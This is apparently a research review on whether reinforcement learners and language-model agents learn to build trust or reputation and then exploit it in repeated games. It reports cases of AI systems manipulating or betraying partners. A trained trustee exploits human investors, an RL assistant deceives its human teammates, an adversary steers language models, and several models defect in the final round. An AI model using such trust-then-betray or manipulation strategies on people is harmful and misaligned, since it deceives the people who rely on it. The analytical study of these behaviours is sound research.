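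The variance of a probability can't exceed one quarter, so in the two-round game cooperation can increase in this way only if $b$ is more than eight times $c$. Russell and colleagues mention only the weaker condition that $b$ exceed four times $c$, but their formula implies the stricter one. The payoffs used by Anastassacos and colleagues would not meet the stricter condition. Longer episodes lower the required ratio, because agents have more rounds in which to benefit from a good partner.

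Two of Russell and colleagues' other rules, always staying and always switching, lead to complete defection. Always staying doesn't help because these agents never react to what a partner does, so a defector loses nothing by keeping the same partner. Surprisingly, a rule that keeps pairs together only if both defected works as well as Out-for-Tat over two rounds. Under that rule, a defector risks being stuck with another defector.

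The analysis describes average learning, but chance also matters. When every agent starts with the same probability, luck in the early games raises it for some and lowers it for others. In the simulations, a higher learning rate strengthened this effect, and a cluster of cooperators could form in a population that began with no variance. Another simulation, with $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, drew the starting probabilities from a distribution with variance 0.05. Cooperation was slightly disadvantageous by the formula (−0.05), but a group of cooperators and a group of defectors still emerged under Out-for-Tat, presumably because chance added the missing variance.

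An agent whose policy is a single probability of cooperating cannot follow a build-then-exploit cycle, because its chance of defecting does not depend on the round or on earlier moves.

The formula also suggests that agents with a separate probability of cooperating in each round would learn to cooperate in the first and defect in the second. In the example, cooperating in the first round gains 1.5 points (2.5 minus 1), while cooperating in the second loses 1. But if every agent did this, none would find a cooperator in the second round, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the first.

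### Agents that learn when to leave

The researchers imposed Out-for-Tat in that analysis, whereas the agents in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) learned for themselves when to leave a partner. Twenty agents played 20 rounds per episode. Before each round, either member of a pair could end the partnership, and the game then matched both at random with others who were free. Agents saw only their current partner's last action, even if it was towards someone else, so a new partner could see whether an agent had just defected. The payoffs were those of the earlier game, except that defecting on a cooperator earned 5 instead of 4.

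In 20 simulations, the agents learned first to defect, within about 500 episodes, then whom to leave, and then to cooperate. By 3,000 episodes, Out-for-Tat and staying with everyone were becoming the dominant rules, and by about 20,000, mutual cooperation was overtaking mutual defection. Nearly 80% of the agents cooperated after 100,000 episodes, and cooperation settled at around 85% in longer runs. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat instead, cooperation also passed 80% but rose faster.

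They argue that agents learn Out-for-Tat before tit-for-tat because it is easier to learn. Keeping a cooperator is always good and leaving a defector does the agent no harm, while retaliating can hurt the agent that retaliates. Once agents leave defectors, cooperators find each other and stay together, which makes cooperation worth learning.

The populations ended up with a mixture of agents that always cooperated and agents that played tit-for-tat. Against such a mixture, a simple build-then-exploit cycle could have paid. Suppose half of an agent's partners are of each kind. All of them cooperate with an agent whose last action was cooperative, but after a defection only the unconditional half still do. The average payoffs per round are then:

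| Conduct | Payoff with a clean last action | Payoff after a defection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | does not arise | 3 |
| Always defect | does not arise after the first round | 3 (half 5, half 1) | 3 |
| Alternate, cooperating after each defection | 5 (defects) | 1.5 (cooperates; half 3, half 0) | 3.25 |

Alternation is the shortest cycle, with one cooperative act between betrayals, and here it beats both always cooperating and always defecting. The comparison is rough because an agent whose partner leaves can only meet other agents without partners, and defectors may be more common among them. The agents could not have learned to alternate deliberately, though, because that requires knowing their own last action, and they saw only their partner's.

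With the payoffs of Anastassacos and colleagues, the same alternation would have no advantage. Defecting earns exactly one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so alternating earns the average of what always cooperating and always defecting earn, leaving aside any extra games that a good record attracts. Raising the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 5 is enough to change this.

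### Defect first, cooperate later

Leung and Turrini's agents knew how a stranger had last behaved. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), agents carry no record from one partnership to the next, so each plays the first round without knowing how its new partner has behaved before. It then sees what the partner did and decides whether to stay. An agent can use one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

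The agents learned to defect on every new partner, stay with that partner anyway, and cooperate from the second meeting onwards. Game theorists call such a low-payoff opening a hazing period. Cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes. When the experimenters allowed separate policies for the first, second and later meetings, most agents defected in the first two, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes.

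Hazing reverses the build-then-exploit order, with agents defecting on a new partner first and cooperating later. A new partner will probably defect, so an agent that cooperates at the first meeting usually gains nothing by it. Hazing also helps keep partnerships together, because an agent that leaves must go through it again with a new partner.

Early in training, many agents instead defected on a new partner, left if that partner had cooperated, and looked for another cooperator to exploit. The next partner could not know what had happened, so the agents had no reputation to rebuild. This strategy resembles the re-entry fraud in the simulated markets. The strategy became less useful as more agents learned to defect on strangers, because there were fewer trusting partners.

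These agents could also have learned to build and exploit trust within each partnership by cooperating at the first meeting, defecting at the second, and then leaving to repeat this with someone new. That would be a cycle of sorts, although the trust would rest on one partner's experience instead of a public record. Once everyone defects on strangers, this strategy earns 0 at the first meeting and at most 5 at the second, for an average of at most 2.5 per round. Partners who defect once and then cooperate for the rest of a 20-round episode each average 2.9. The order that Russell and colleagues found therefore reflects the incentives in that population and not just a limit on what the agents could represent.

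Fan, Leung and Turrini extend learned partner choice beyond pairs in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, which studies agents that learn both how to play and whom to link to in a network. Cooperation is harder to establish in a network because a cooperator can be linked to many defectors at once.

### A public score and the power to punish

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out that agents judged only by their last action could cooperate occasionally to win a partner and then exploit it. They add that Anastassacos and colleagues did not explore this possibility. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave their own agents a public score, kept throughout training, that rose by one for each cooperation and fell by one for each defection.

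In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments with partner choice, five agents each chose a partner at the start of an episode and played ten rounds with it. The chosen agent could not refuse. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment) or an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), depending on the version. Punishing a defector added two points to the punisher's score, while punishing a cooperator took away three. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested each kind of punishment alone and both together, with and without partner choice, and repeated each version 20 times.

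Whether the agents learned to cooperate depended on whether punishing defectors gave them a net gain in reward. Each punishment took ten units of reward from the punisher and three from the target. Under one scheme, an agent that punished a defector got seven units back, a net loss of three. The agents then didn't learn to punish, and every population ended in defection, even with partner choice and public scores. Under the other scheme, the punisher got twelve units back, a net gain of two, and every version reached high levels of cooperation. Populations with both kinds of punishment reached them fastest, but those with direct punishment and partner choice earned the most total reward because they wasted the least on punishing cooperators.

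The failure under the first scheme seems to contradict the results of Anastassacos and colleagues, whose agents learned to cooperate through partner choice without a punishment stage, but the designs differ in several ways. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could change partners only every ten rounds, and they trained for 2,000 episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues' populations were still in their first phase after 2,000 episodes, although the two experiments defined an episode differently.

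A lifetime score may be no harder to exploit than a record of one action, because a high score, though slow to earn, is also slow to lose. An agent 40 points ahead of a rival could defect in 20 games in a row before the rival, cooperating every time, caught up. Rewarding punishment creates another way to exploit the score. In the third-party versions, an agent could lose a point by defecting on its own partner, then gain two by punishing a defector elsewhere. Its score would rise by one, as if it had cooperated. It could keep exploiting its partner without having to repair its reputation as long as there were other defectors to punish.

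Nobody knows whether any agent learned to build a reputation and then exploit it. In the third-party versions, the playing network received both agents' scores as input, so it could have learned to defect more when its own score was high. But Dasgupta and Musolesi report the behavior of whole populations, such as the share of cooperative actions in each episode, not how each agent's defections varied with its score. In that data, a few agents that exploited their reputations in a mostly cooperative population would look much like a few that defected at random.

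They do report another kind of cycle. Under direct punishment without partner choice, cooperation rose and fell slightly late in training. Each rise was followed by more free-riding and then more punishment. These were training oscillations, since the agents were still learning, and they disappeared with partner choice.

### What the agents could have learned

None of the agents could see how many rounds remained, so none could have learned to time its defections to a known end. What else an agent could have learned depends on what it saw when it decided whether to cooperate.

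| Study | What an agent saw | Timing it could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | The partner's last action | Only a response to the partner |
| Russell and colleagues, fixed partner rules | Nothing | None |
| Leung and Turrini | The partner's last action | Only a response to the partner |
| Russell and colleagues, *Defection at First Sight* | The stage of the partnership and, after the first meeting, the partner's last action | Defection at a chosen stage of each partnership |
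| Dasgupta and Musolesi, direct punishment only | Its own and the partner's last action | Alternation, by defecting after its own cooperation |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, third-party or both kinds of punishment | Both agents' last actions and public scores | Defection timed to reputation |

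## Would a reinforcement learner find the cycle if it could see its own reputation and the clock?

In theory it would, provided that its partners follow fixed rules and the cycle earns more reward than the alternatives. There is much less evidence from trained agents. One agent learned to build trust and then exploit it in a ten-round game, but its designers don't report it repeating the cycle. Studies of learners with reputation scores have mostly measured how much a population cooperates, not when individual agents defect.

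### Learning the cycle against fixed rules

In the worked model with the stronger temptation, an agent with reputation $s$ has $s+1$ partners. It earns 1 point from each by honesty or 4 by exploitation, which resets its reputation to zero. The partners never change their rule, so the learner faces the same problem throughout. Tabular Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network, converges on the best policy in such a problem if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate.

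Two of its updates matter most here. The first applies when the agent exploits with a full reputation, and the second when it acts honestly just after spending that reputation:

$$Q(4,\text{exploit}) \leftarrow Q(4,\text{exploit}) + \eta\,[\,20 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(0,a') - Q(4,\text{exploit})\,]$$

$$Q(0,\text{honest}) \leftarrow Q(0,\text{honest}) + \eta\,[\,1 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(1,a') - Q(0,\text{honest})\,]$$

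The first update contains the value of having no reputation, $\max Q(0,a')$, which depends on what the agent can earn at reputation 1, and so on up to the cap. So the estimate for exploiting immediately comes to include the profit from rebuilding its reputation and exploiting again.

This takes several rounds of the cycle. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, each correction replaces the old estimate entirely, and the agent happens to exploit only at the cap. On its first climb back, only the last step shows the value of a full reputation, because only that step leads directly to the cap. Each further climb carries the information one step lower. The agent's estimate for exploiting at the cap is 20 the first time, then 20.9, 22.5 and 24.7. On the fifth exploitation it jumps to 39.1, because the value of rebuilding has finally reached the bottom of the scale. With continued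 practice the estimates settle at these values:

| Reputation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 51.9 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 65.1 |
| Exploit | 50.7 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 66.7 |

Honesty is worth more than defection at every reputation level except the highest, so the finished policy builds its reputation, defects when it reaches the top level, and then rebuilds. But the values of the two actions never differ by more than about 4%, so in a noisier market the agent would need a lot of experience to learn which is better.

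### Patience and exploration

The result also depends on $\gamma$, which the experimenter chooses. A habitual cheat gives up 3 points per partner by acting honestly for one round below the cap. If it exploits in the next round, it earns 4 more points for each of those partners than it would have with no reputation. The delay is worthwhile only if $4\gamma$ exceeds 3. When $\gamma$ is below 0.75, the best policy is to exploit in every round, and a learner that found this policy would never build a reputation.

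With the weaker temptation, where exploitation earns 2 points per partner, the best policy in the same market depends on $\gamma$. Constant exploitation is best when $\gamma$ is below 0.5, the cycle between 0.5 and about 0.68, and steady honesty above that. Researchers who tested only one value of $\gamma$ could easily mistake an effect of that choice for a general tendency of learning agents.

Exploration is a further obstacle. In the earlier case with the stronger temptation and $\gamma$ at 0.9, an agent that has learned to cheat in every round values doing so at 40. If it tried one honest round, exploited two partners and then went back to constant cheating, it would get 40.6. That improvement is small, but it gives the learner a way to reach a better policy gradually.

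A market in which partners returned only once a reputation was complete would offer no such steps. The agent would have to make four honest choices in a row by chance. If it picks one of the two actions at random in a tenth of rounds, it makes an unplanned honest choice in 5% of all rounds, and four in a row happen about once in 160,000 attempts. A learner could train for a long time without discovering a highly rewarding cycle.

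### What the clock adds

In a game with a known end, the agent needs to estimate the value of each action for every combination of reputation and rounds left. In the last round, an action's value is only its immediate payoff. In the round before, it also includes the best payoff the agent can get in the last round, and so on back to the start.

In a ten-round game where the agent begins with a full reputation and values all rounds equally, the best plan under the stronger temptation is to exploit in the first round, once around the middle, and again in the last. This earns 72 points, compared with 50 for steady honesty. An agent that sees its reputation but not the clock can earn at most 65 by following a fixed rule. It can still cycle, but after the first betrayal it always rebuilds to the same level before exploiting again, so it can't adjust each build-up to the rounds that remain. Its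 last betrayal falls in the last round only if the game happens to be the right length.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that when an agent can't see how much time is left, situations that differ only in the time remaining look identical to it, a problem known as state aliasing. The game sometimes continues after such a situation and sometimes stops, so the agent averages over values that should be separate.

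The simplest example from Pardo and colleagues resembles a last-round betrayal. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent can learn this plan if it sees the remaining time. Otherwise, its best workable policy is never to jump. Pardo and colleagues also showed, in a small grid world with a three-step limit, that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy when it keeps a separate table for each time step.

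More complex learners also use the clock. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded for distance, learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward as time ran out, because a fall could no longer reduce its reward. These tasks involve no partners, but they show that ordinary training can produce behavior that would sharply reduce later reward if the episode continued.

How the learning algorithm handles time limits also matters in experiments meant to represent an endless market. Researchers usually cut training into fixed-length episodes for convenience. If the algorithm treats the cut as the real end, the agent gives no weight to the reputation it still holds at that point. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the final state at such cuts, so that the agent learns as though the task continued. Without that correction, a tendency to exploit could come from the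 training procedure rather than the market.

### When the partners learn as well

Once partners also learn, the agent's environment keeps changing and the guarantee for Q-learning no longer holds. An agent may learn that its partners reward a good reputation, only for them to stop doing so. Its partners may also never learn to use reputations, and then the effort of building one is wasted.

That second failure was common in the experiments in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021). Ten Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners, rather than choosing them as in the 2019 experiment. Each had a public reputation, good or bad. A central rule gave a good reputation to agents that cooperated with good partners or defected on bad ones, and a bad reputation to those that did the opposite.

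When cooperating meant giving up 1 point to give a partner 5, the Q-learning agents mostly learned to defect and ignore reputations. The reputation rule made almost no difference. Models in which agents copy successful strategies predict about 70% cooperation under the same conditions. Even when the partner gained ten times what the cooperator gave up, the Q-learning agents cooperated only about 40% of the time. If everyone defects regardless of reputation, no single agent gains by earning a good one, so the population can keep defecting.

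Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they fixed some agents to cooperate only with partners of good reputation. When these made up 20% of the population, the other agents reliably learned to cooperate, mostly by adopting the same strategy. Second, they added to each agent's reward the payoff its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, partly because the agents didn't always agree on which label meant "good". With both remedies, fixing 5% of the agents was enough to reach at least 90% cooperation.

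When agents also had to learn how to assign reputations, cooperation reached only about 80%, even with half the population fixed and the extra reward in place.

These agents were poorly equipped to learn a build-then-exploit cycle because their learning algorithm used the opponent's reputation as its state and apparently left out their own, although the study's classification of strategies allows for both. The cycle would also have earned less than steady cooperation against partners who cooperate only with agents in good standing. An agent that betrayed a good partner would earn 5 points, then lose 1 while repairing its reputation with a partner that defected on it, for an average of 2 points per round, compared with 4 for steady cooperation. The study did not measure whether defection depended on the agent's own standing, but finding no such dependence in this game would be little evidence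 about markets where the cycle is profitable.

### Learners with reputation scores

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents their own reputation as an input. They placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing with the same four neighbors. One neural network used the reputations of the agent and its neighbors to decide whether to cooperate, and another learned to rate the neighbors. Each agent's reputation was a running average of the ratings it received.

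In the main version, reputation also multiplied part of an agent's payoff, so a bad reputation lowered the payoff whether or not anyone reacted to it. A second version removed this effect and left reputation only as information, which makes it the better test of whether agents learn to value what others think of them. Cooperation in the second version reached 95% in a mild prisoner's dilemma but was absent in a harsher one, where the main version still reached 98%.

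The agents could therefore have learned to defect at a high reputation, but Ren and colleagues did not measure whether they did. They report that defectors' average reputation was below 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale at the end of training. This suggests that defectors defected habitually rather than after building a good reputation, though an average could hide a few exceptions. The agents also could not time their defection for the end, because their inputs did not include a clock. Nor could they refuse to interact with a neighbor.

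Two models from 2026 give reputation a different role. In *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent with well-regarded neighbors learns from their average payoff as well as its own. It decides what to do based on how many agents in its neighborhood, itself included, cooperated last time. Its own reputation affects what its neighbors learn but is not an input to its own decisions.

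Even so, some of these agents kept switching between cooperation and defection, which held their reputations near the middle of the scale. This happened at a level of temptation where some populations collapsed into defection and others settled at about 80% cooperation. The switching may not be a build-then-exploit cycle, though it resembles one, because the agents were still learning and could have been reacting to changes around them. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the order of the agents' moves. An agent that can't see its own reputation could time its defections to that reputation only indirectly, for example by using its last action as a cue.

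In the other model, from *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's reputation contributes to its reward and determines how often it tries a random action. Agents with worse reputations than their neighbors can explore more, which gives them more chances to try cooperating and recover. The learned choice depends only on the agent's last action, which is enough to represent the shortest cycle, in which an agent defects after cooperating and cooperates after defecting.

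The reputation rule in this model readily allows such behavior. In one setting, a defector with a reputation of 50 or more (out of 100) loses three points, while a cooperator below 50 gains three. An agent that defects at 50 can therefore return there by cooperating once. Below 50, a defection lowers reputation by only one point, so an agent can defect three times for every cooperation with no net loss.

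The learned values are nevertheless evidence against alternation. As the researchers strengthened the asymmetry, agents on average came to prefer repeating their last action, and the population separated into high-reputation cooperators and low-reputation defectors. Under the symmetric rule, a noticeable share of agents were high-reputation defectors, but Li and colleagues report only how many there were, not whether the same agents later rebuilt their reputations. Neighbors were also unlikely to be victims of a false reputation, since they did not consult reputation when deciding whether to cooperate.

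### A trained trustee that builds trust and then spends it

The clearest demonstration of learned exploitation comes from a trust game with human investors. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to play the trustee for ten rounds. In each round, the investor could send the trustee up to 20 units. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total.

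The researchers first recorded how 232 people invested when repayments were random, and trained a model to imitate them. The trustee then learned by Q-learning against this model, which stayed fixed while the trustee trained. Theory predicts success in a similar setting, but the guarantee applies to Q-learning with tables of estimates and does not extend to neural networks. The trustee saw the round number, the current investment and the model's internal summary of the investor's experience. This summary worked much like a reputation because it indicated how the investor was likely to respond next.

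One version of the trustee learned to maximise its own earnings and then played against 209 people. It began with high repayments, cut them sharply once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. When an early investment was only 20% of the investor's money, it sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

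Early generosity alone does not reveal such a plan. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another trustee to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it also made large repayments at first to encourage investment. Unlike the first trustee, it later repaid in proportion to what it received. A test that ended after the first few rounds might not have distinguished the two.

The experiment shows that a reinforcement learner can discover how to build trust and then profit from it without being programmed to do so. The reported strategy has only one build-up and one decline, so it is not a full cycle. The experiment also does not cleanly separate timing based on trust from timing based on the clock. Repayments depended on both the investment and the round, but trust grew as time ran out, and every game had the same known length. There was also no partner choice, because investors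 could invest less but could not switch to another trustee.

Related work suggests that learners can also influence other kinds of partners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied the same training method to four language models, now several generations old, in a trust game and a simpler choice task. In the choice task, an adversary controlled when each of two options paid out but had to give both the same number of potential rewards. The adversary raised Gemini-1.5's choices of the target option from 38% to 94%, and GPT-3.5's from 30% to 68%. The task involves no betrayal, but the result shows that a learned model of a language model's habits can be enough to steer it. In *Learning to Lie*, a reinforcement-learning assistant learned how its human teammates' trust changed and used this to worsen the team's decisions.

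The reputation-score models and the trust experiment described here do not demonstrate a finished policy that builds a reputation, exploits it and builds it again. This conclusion does not extend to learners trained as sellers against online rating systems, or to learners that see the round number in other finite games, where a demonstration may already exist.

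## Do language-model agents hold back betrayal until the end of a repeated game?

Some language-model agents do hold back betrayal until the end. In ten-round games with a known end, several of Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated in many games up to the ninth round but almost never in the tenth. Some of Anthropic's Claude models kept cooperating to the end, and a few other models defected from the start. Players in these games could not change partners, as they can in the experiments of the next section. An agent with a bad record could therefore lose its partner's cooperation, but the partner could not leave, so the approaching end was the main reason to defect.

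### How a known end undermines cooperation

Backward induction is reasoning from a known last round back to the first. For example, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player might earn 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players will defect in round ten and get 1 point each whatever they do in round nine, so cooperating in round nine gains them nothing later, and they defect then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow this reasoning earn 10 points each over the game, but would have earned 30 each by always cooperating.

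This argument requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish and will follow it too. A little doubt changes the best plan. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability $p$ and otherwise always defects. An agent could defect throughout, or it could play tit-for-tat itself until the last round and defect only then. Over $n$ rounds, the second plan earns $2(n-1)$ points more against a tit-for-tat partner and loses 1 point, in the first round, against a constant defector. It is better on average when

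$$2(n-1)\,p > 1-p, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{1}{2n-1}.$$

A selfish agent can do better by cooperating until the last round and then betraying its partner than by defecting throughout, if the partner is likely enough to play tit-for-tat. The probability required is one in three in a two-round game, but only one in nineteen in a ten-round game. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) showed that this kind of uncertainty about a partner can support cooperation even in equilibrium, because a selfish player gains by appearing cooperative until the end is near.

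People also cooperate early and defect late. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts human cooperation in the final round of such games at 10% to 20%, citing *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) among other work. So most people see the reason to defect in the last round, but they don't extend that reasoning back to the first.

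### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers. The analysis of how games end covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from games in which players can cooperate or exploit others' cooperation. These games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several games about contributing to a shared pot or sparing a shared resource. The prompt included the total number of rounds, the current round number and all earlier moves, so the models knew when the game would end. The options were labelled with neutral letters such as J and F.

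Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, copies of themselves, and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, five times in each combination. The other nine, which included the developers' more capable and expensive models, played only the scripts, once per game. None of the scripts bases its moves on how many rounds are left. The table gives the percentage of sequences in which a model cooperated in the first round and in the last two.

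| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
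| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 sequences in round nine and in none in round ten. Its cooperation stayed between 54% and 66% from round three to round nine, so the approaching end had little visible effect before the last round. GPT-4.1 also fell sharply, from 32 of 68 sequences to one. Affonso calls a model a strategic exploiter if it cooperates more than half the time in round nine and less than a tenth of the time in round ten. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the round-nine threshold. But a model's cooperation in round nine depends heavily on how many of its partners have already defected on it, so the size of the final drop is a better guide to whether it holds back betrayal until the end.

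Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 sequences in round nine and 41 in round ten, the last round. Its 43% defection rate in the last round is compatible with hardly any betrayal, because it usually copied its partner's previous move. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected. A model that plays this way would also defect in round ten against any script that defected in round nine, and some of the scripts defect often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did react to the end of the game, cooperating in 53 of 87 sequences in round nine but only 28 in round ten.

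Affonso suggests that the steadier Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that fairness and mutual benefit appear in their written reasoning even in the last round. The study can't rule out that these models don't apply backward induction to the choice, since a model that habitually plays something like tit-for-tat would make the same moves.

Affonso uses the theory of Kreps and colleagues to explain the Gemini 3 models' play, saying that the model builds an expectation of cooperation and exploits it when punishment is no longer possible. The model's wording fits this account, since it often refers to trust and reputation up to round nine and to defection in round ten. The moves also have a simpler explanation. Cooperating nine times and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat in the game above. It earns 32 points, against 30 for cooperating throughout and 30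 for defecting in the last two rounds. A model could make the same moves without planning a betrayal from the start, by playing tit-for-tat until round ten and only then taking into account that its partner can't retaliate.

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated in any round, so they had little trust to exploit at the end.

The human figure of 10% to 20% is only a rough benchmark for these models. People in the laboratory usually play other people, who may defect early because they expect a betrayal, while the models played scripts, which never defect for that reason. The model averages also pool games with different incentives, and they may not carry over to newer models, since cooperation changed a lot between versions. It fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smallest models, and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash series.

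### Smaller concessions near the end

An agent in a prisoner's dilemma must cooperate fully or defect fully. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used games in which an agent can also cheat a little. In one of them, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If they produce $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first firm's profit is

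$$x_1\,(15-x_1-x_2).$$

The two firms earn the most together when each produces 3.75 units, for a profit of about 28.1 each. But each could then earn more by producing extra, so in a single round selfish firms end up producing 5 units each, for a profit of 25 each. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro began at 5 units. One cut its output in the second round, the other followed in the third, and by the fifth both had reached 3.75.

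As the end approached, the concessions shrank. In round nine, one agent raised its output to 4.5 units while the other stayed at 3.75, which raised its own profit to 30.4 and cut its partner's to 25.3. The most profitable output, 5.625 units, would have earned it 31.6, so it took about two-thirds of the gain available from cheating. In the final round, an agent produced 5.25 units, the most profitable reply to an opponent producing 4.5.

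Yao and colleagues express such choices as the weight an agent places on its partner's profit. The weight is 1 when both firms produce 3.75. It was 0.6 in round nine and zero in the last round. They propose that the weight shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left, but their data do not support a steady decline. Their formula puts the weight below 1 after the first round, yet the observed weight reached 1.0 in round five. A rapid fall at the end fits their numbers better and resembles what Gemini 3 Pro did in the prisoner's dilemma.

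The evidence is a few illustrated runs with one model. Some prompts also included advice to cooperate and instructions to punish an opponent who exploited the agent, which may partly explain the early concessions. When Yao and colleagues left out the number of rounds, the agents behaved erratically, sometimes as if only the current round counted and sometimes as if many more would follow.

### When the players cannot see the end

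An experiment can reveal betrayal timed to the end of a game only if the players know when it will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found that one of their own experiments did not meet this condition. Seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could exchange messages and promises. The first version of the paper described a game whose last round was hidden and fell between the seventh and the fifteenth, though the players knew the upper limit. It compared the models' cooperation with the prediction of backward induction.

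They checked the program and found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompt showed only the current round number. The models had cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid moves, right up to round 15. The models had no way of knowing that round 15 was the last, so these results don't show whether they would still cooperate in a round they knew was the last.

The audit also traced an apparent decline in cooperation to a technical failure. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76%. Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length before answering, used up its allowance of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before giving an answer in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, and the program recorded each empty answer as a defection. Once Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the empty answers, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five. A researcher using the original records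 could have mistaken the failure for late betrayal.

GPT-5 Mini's cooperation differed widely between experiments, from only 6% of the time in Affonso's games to at least 40% in the audited experiment. That minimum assumes GPT-5 Mini made every defection in the audited experiment, where it made about 1,900 of the roughly 10,500 valid moves and overall cooperation was close to 90%. The hidden end may be one reason for the difference, but the promises, the partners and the wording of the prompt also differed.

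Changing only the wording of a prompt can greatly change how a model plays. In another game from the same audit, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the rules in three ways. GPT-4o Mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and about 65% under the other two, while Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three. Affonso planned to vary the framing of the ten-round games but did not do so at scale, so the final-round results could also depend on how the prompt described the game.

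A random ending allows a fairer test of how models respond to the future, provided that they know the odds. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with six models. Its "trust game" is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, the game continued with probability $\delta$, which was stated in the prompt. The study varied $\delta$ from 0.70 to 0.95, giving an average length of 3.3 to 20 rounds.

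When the game has the same probability $\delta$ of continuing after every round, the expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so an agent gains nothing by delaying betrayal. Against a partner that never forgives, steady cooperation earns an average of $2/(1-\delta)$ points, while immediate betrayal earns 3 and then nothing. Cooperation is therefore better when $\delta$ exceeds one third, and every setting in the experiment was well above that.

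The models nevertheless responded to the expected length of the game. For most of them, payoffs peaked when games averaged about 13 rounds, and cooperation was also near its highest at that length. Longer games helped some models and hurt others. The simple comparison above favors cooperation at every length tested, so it does not explain why length mattered. Yue and colleagues suggest that very short games leave too little time for two players to settle into cooperation.

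Yue and colleagues also measured each model's betrayal rate, meaning how often it defected immediately after its partner had cooperated. The models varied widely, from very cooperative ones that seldom betrayed a partner to more opportunistic ones. But the paper reports one betrayal rate per model, not one for each value of $\delta$, so the results don't show whether the prospect of a longer game makes betrayal rarer. The rate also counts some punishment as betrayal. If a player keeps defecting to punish a single defection, its betrayal rate goes up each time its partner cooperates to try to make peace.

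### Betrayal from the first round

Some language-model agents exploit others before building any reputation. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn and chose their actual actions, which could differ from the announcements. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The next round's planning prompt included these ratings.

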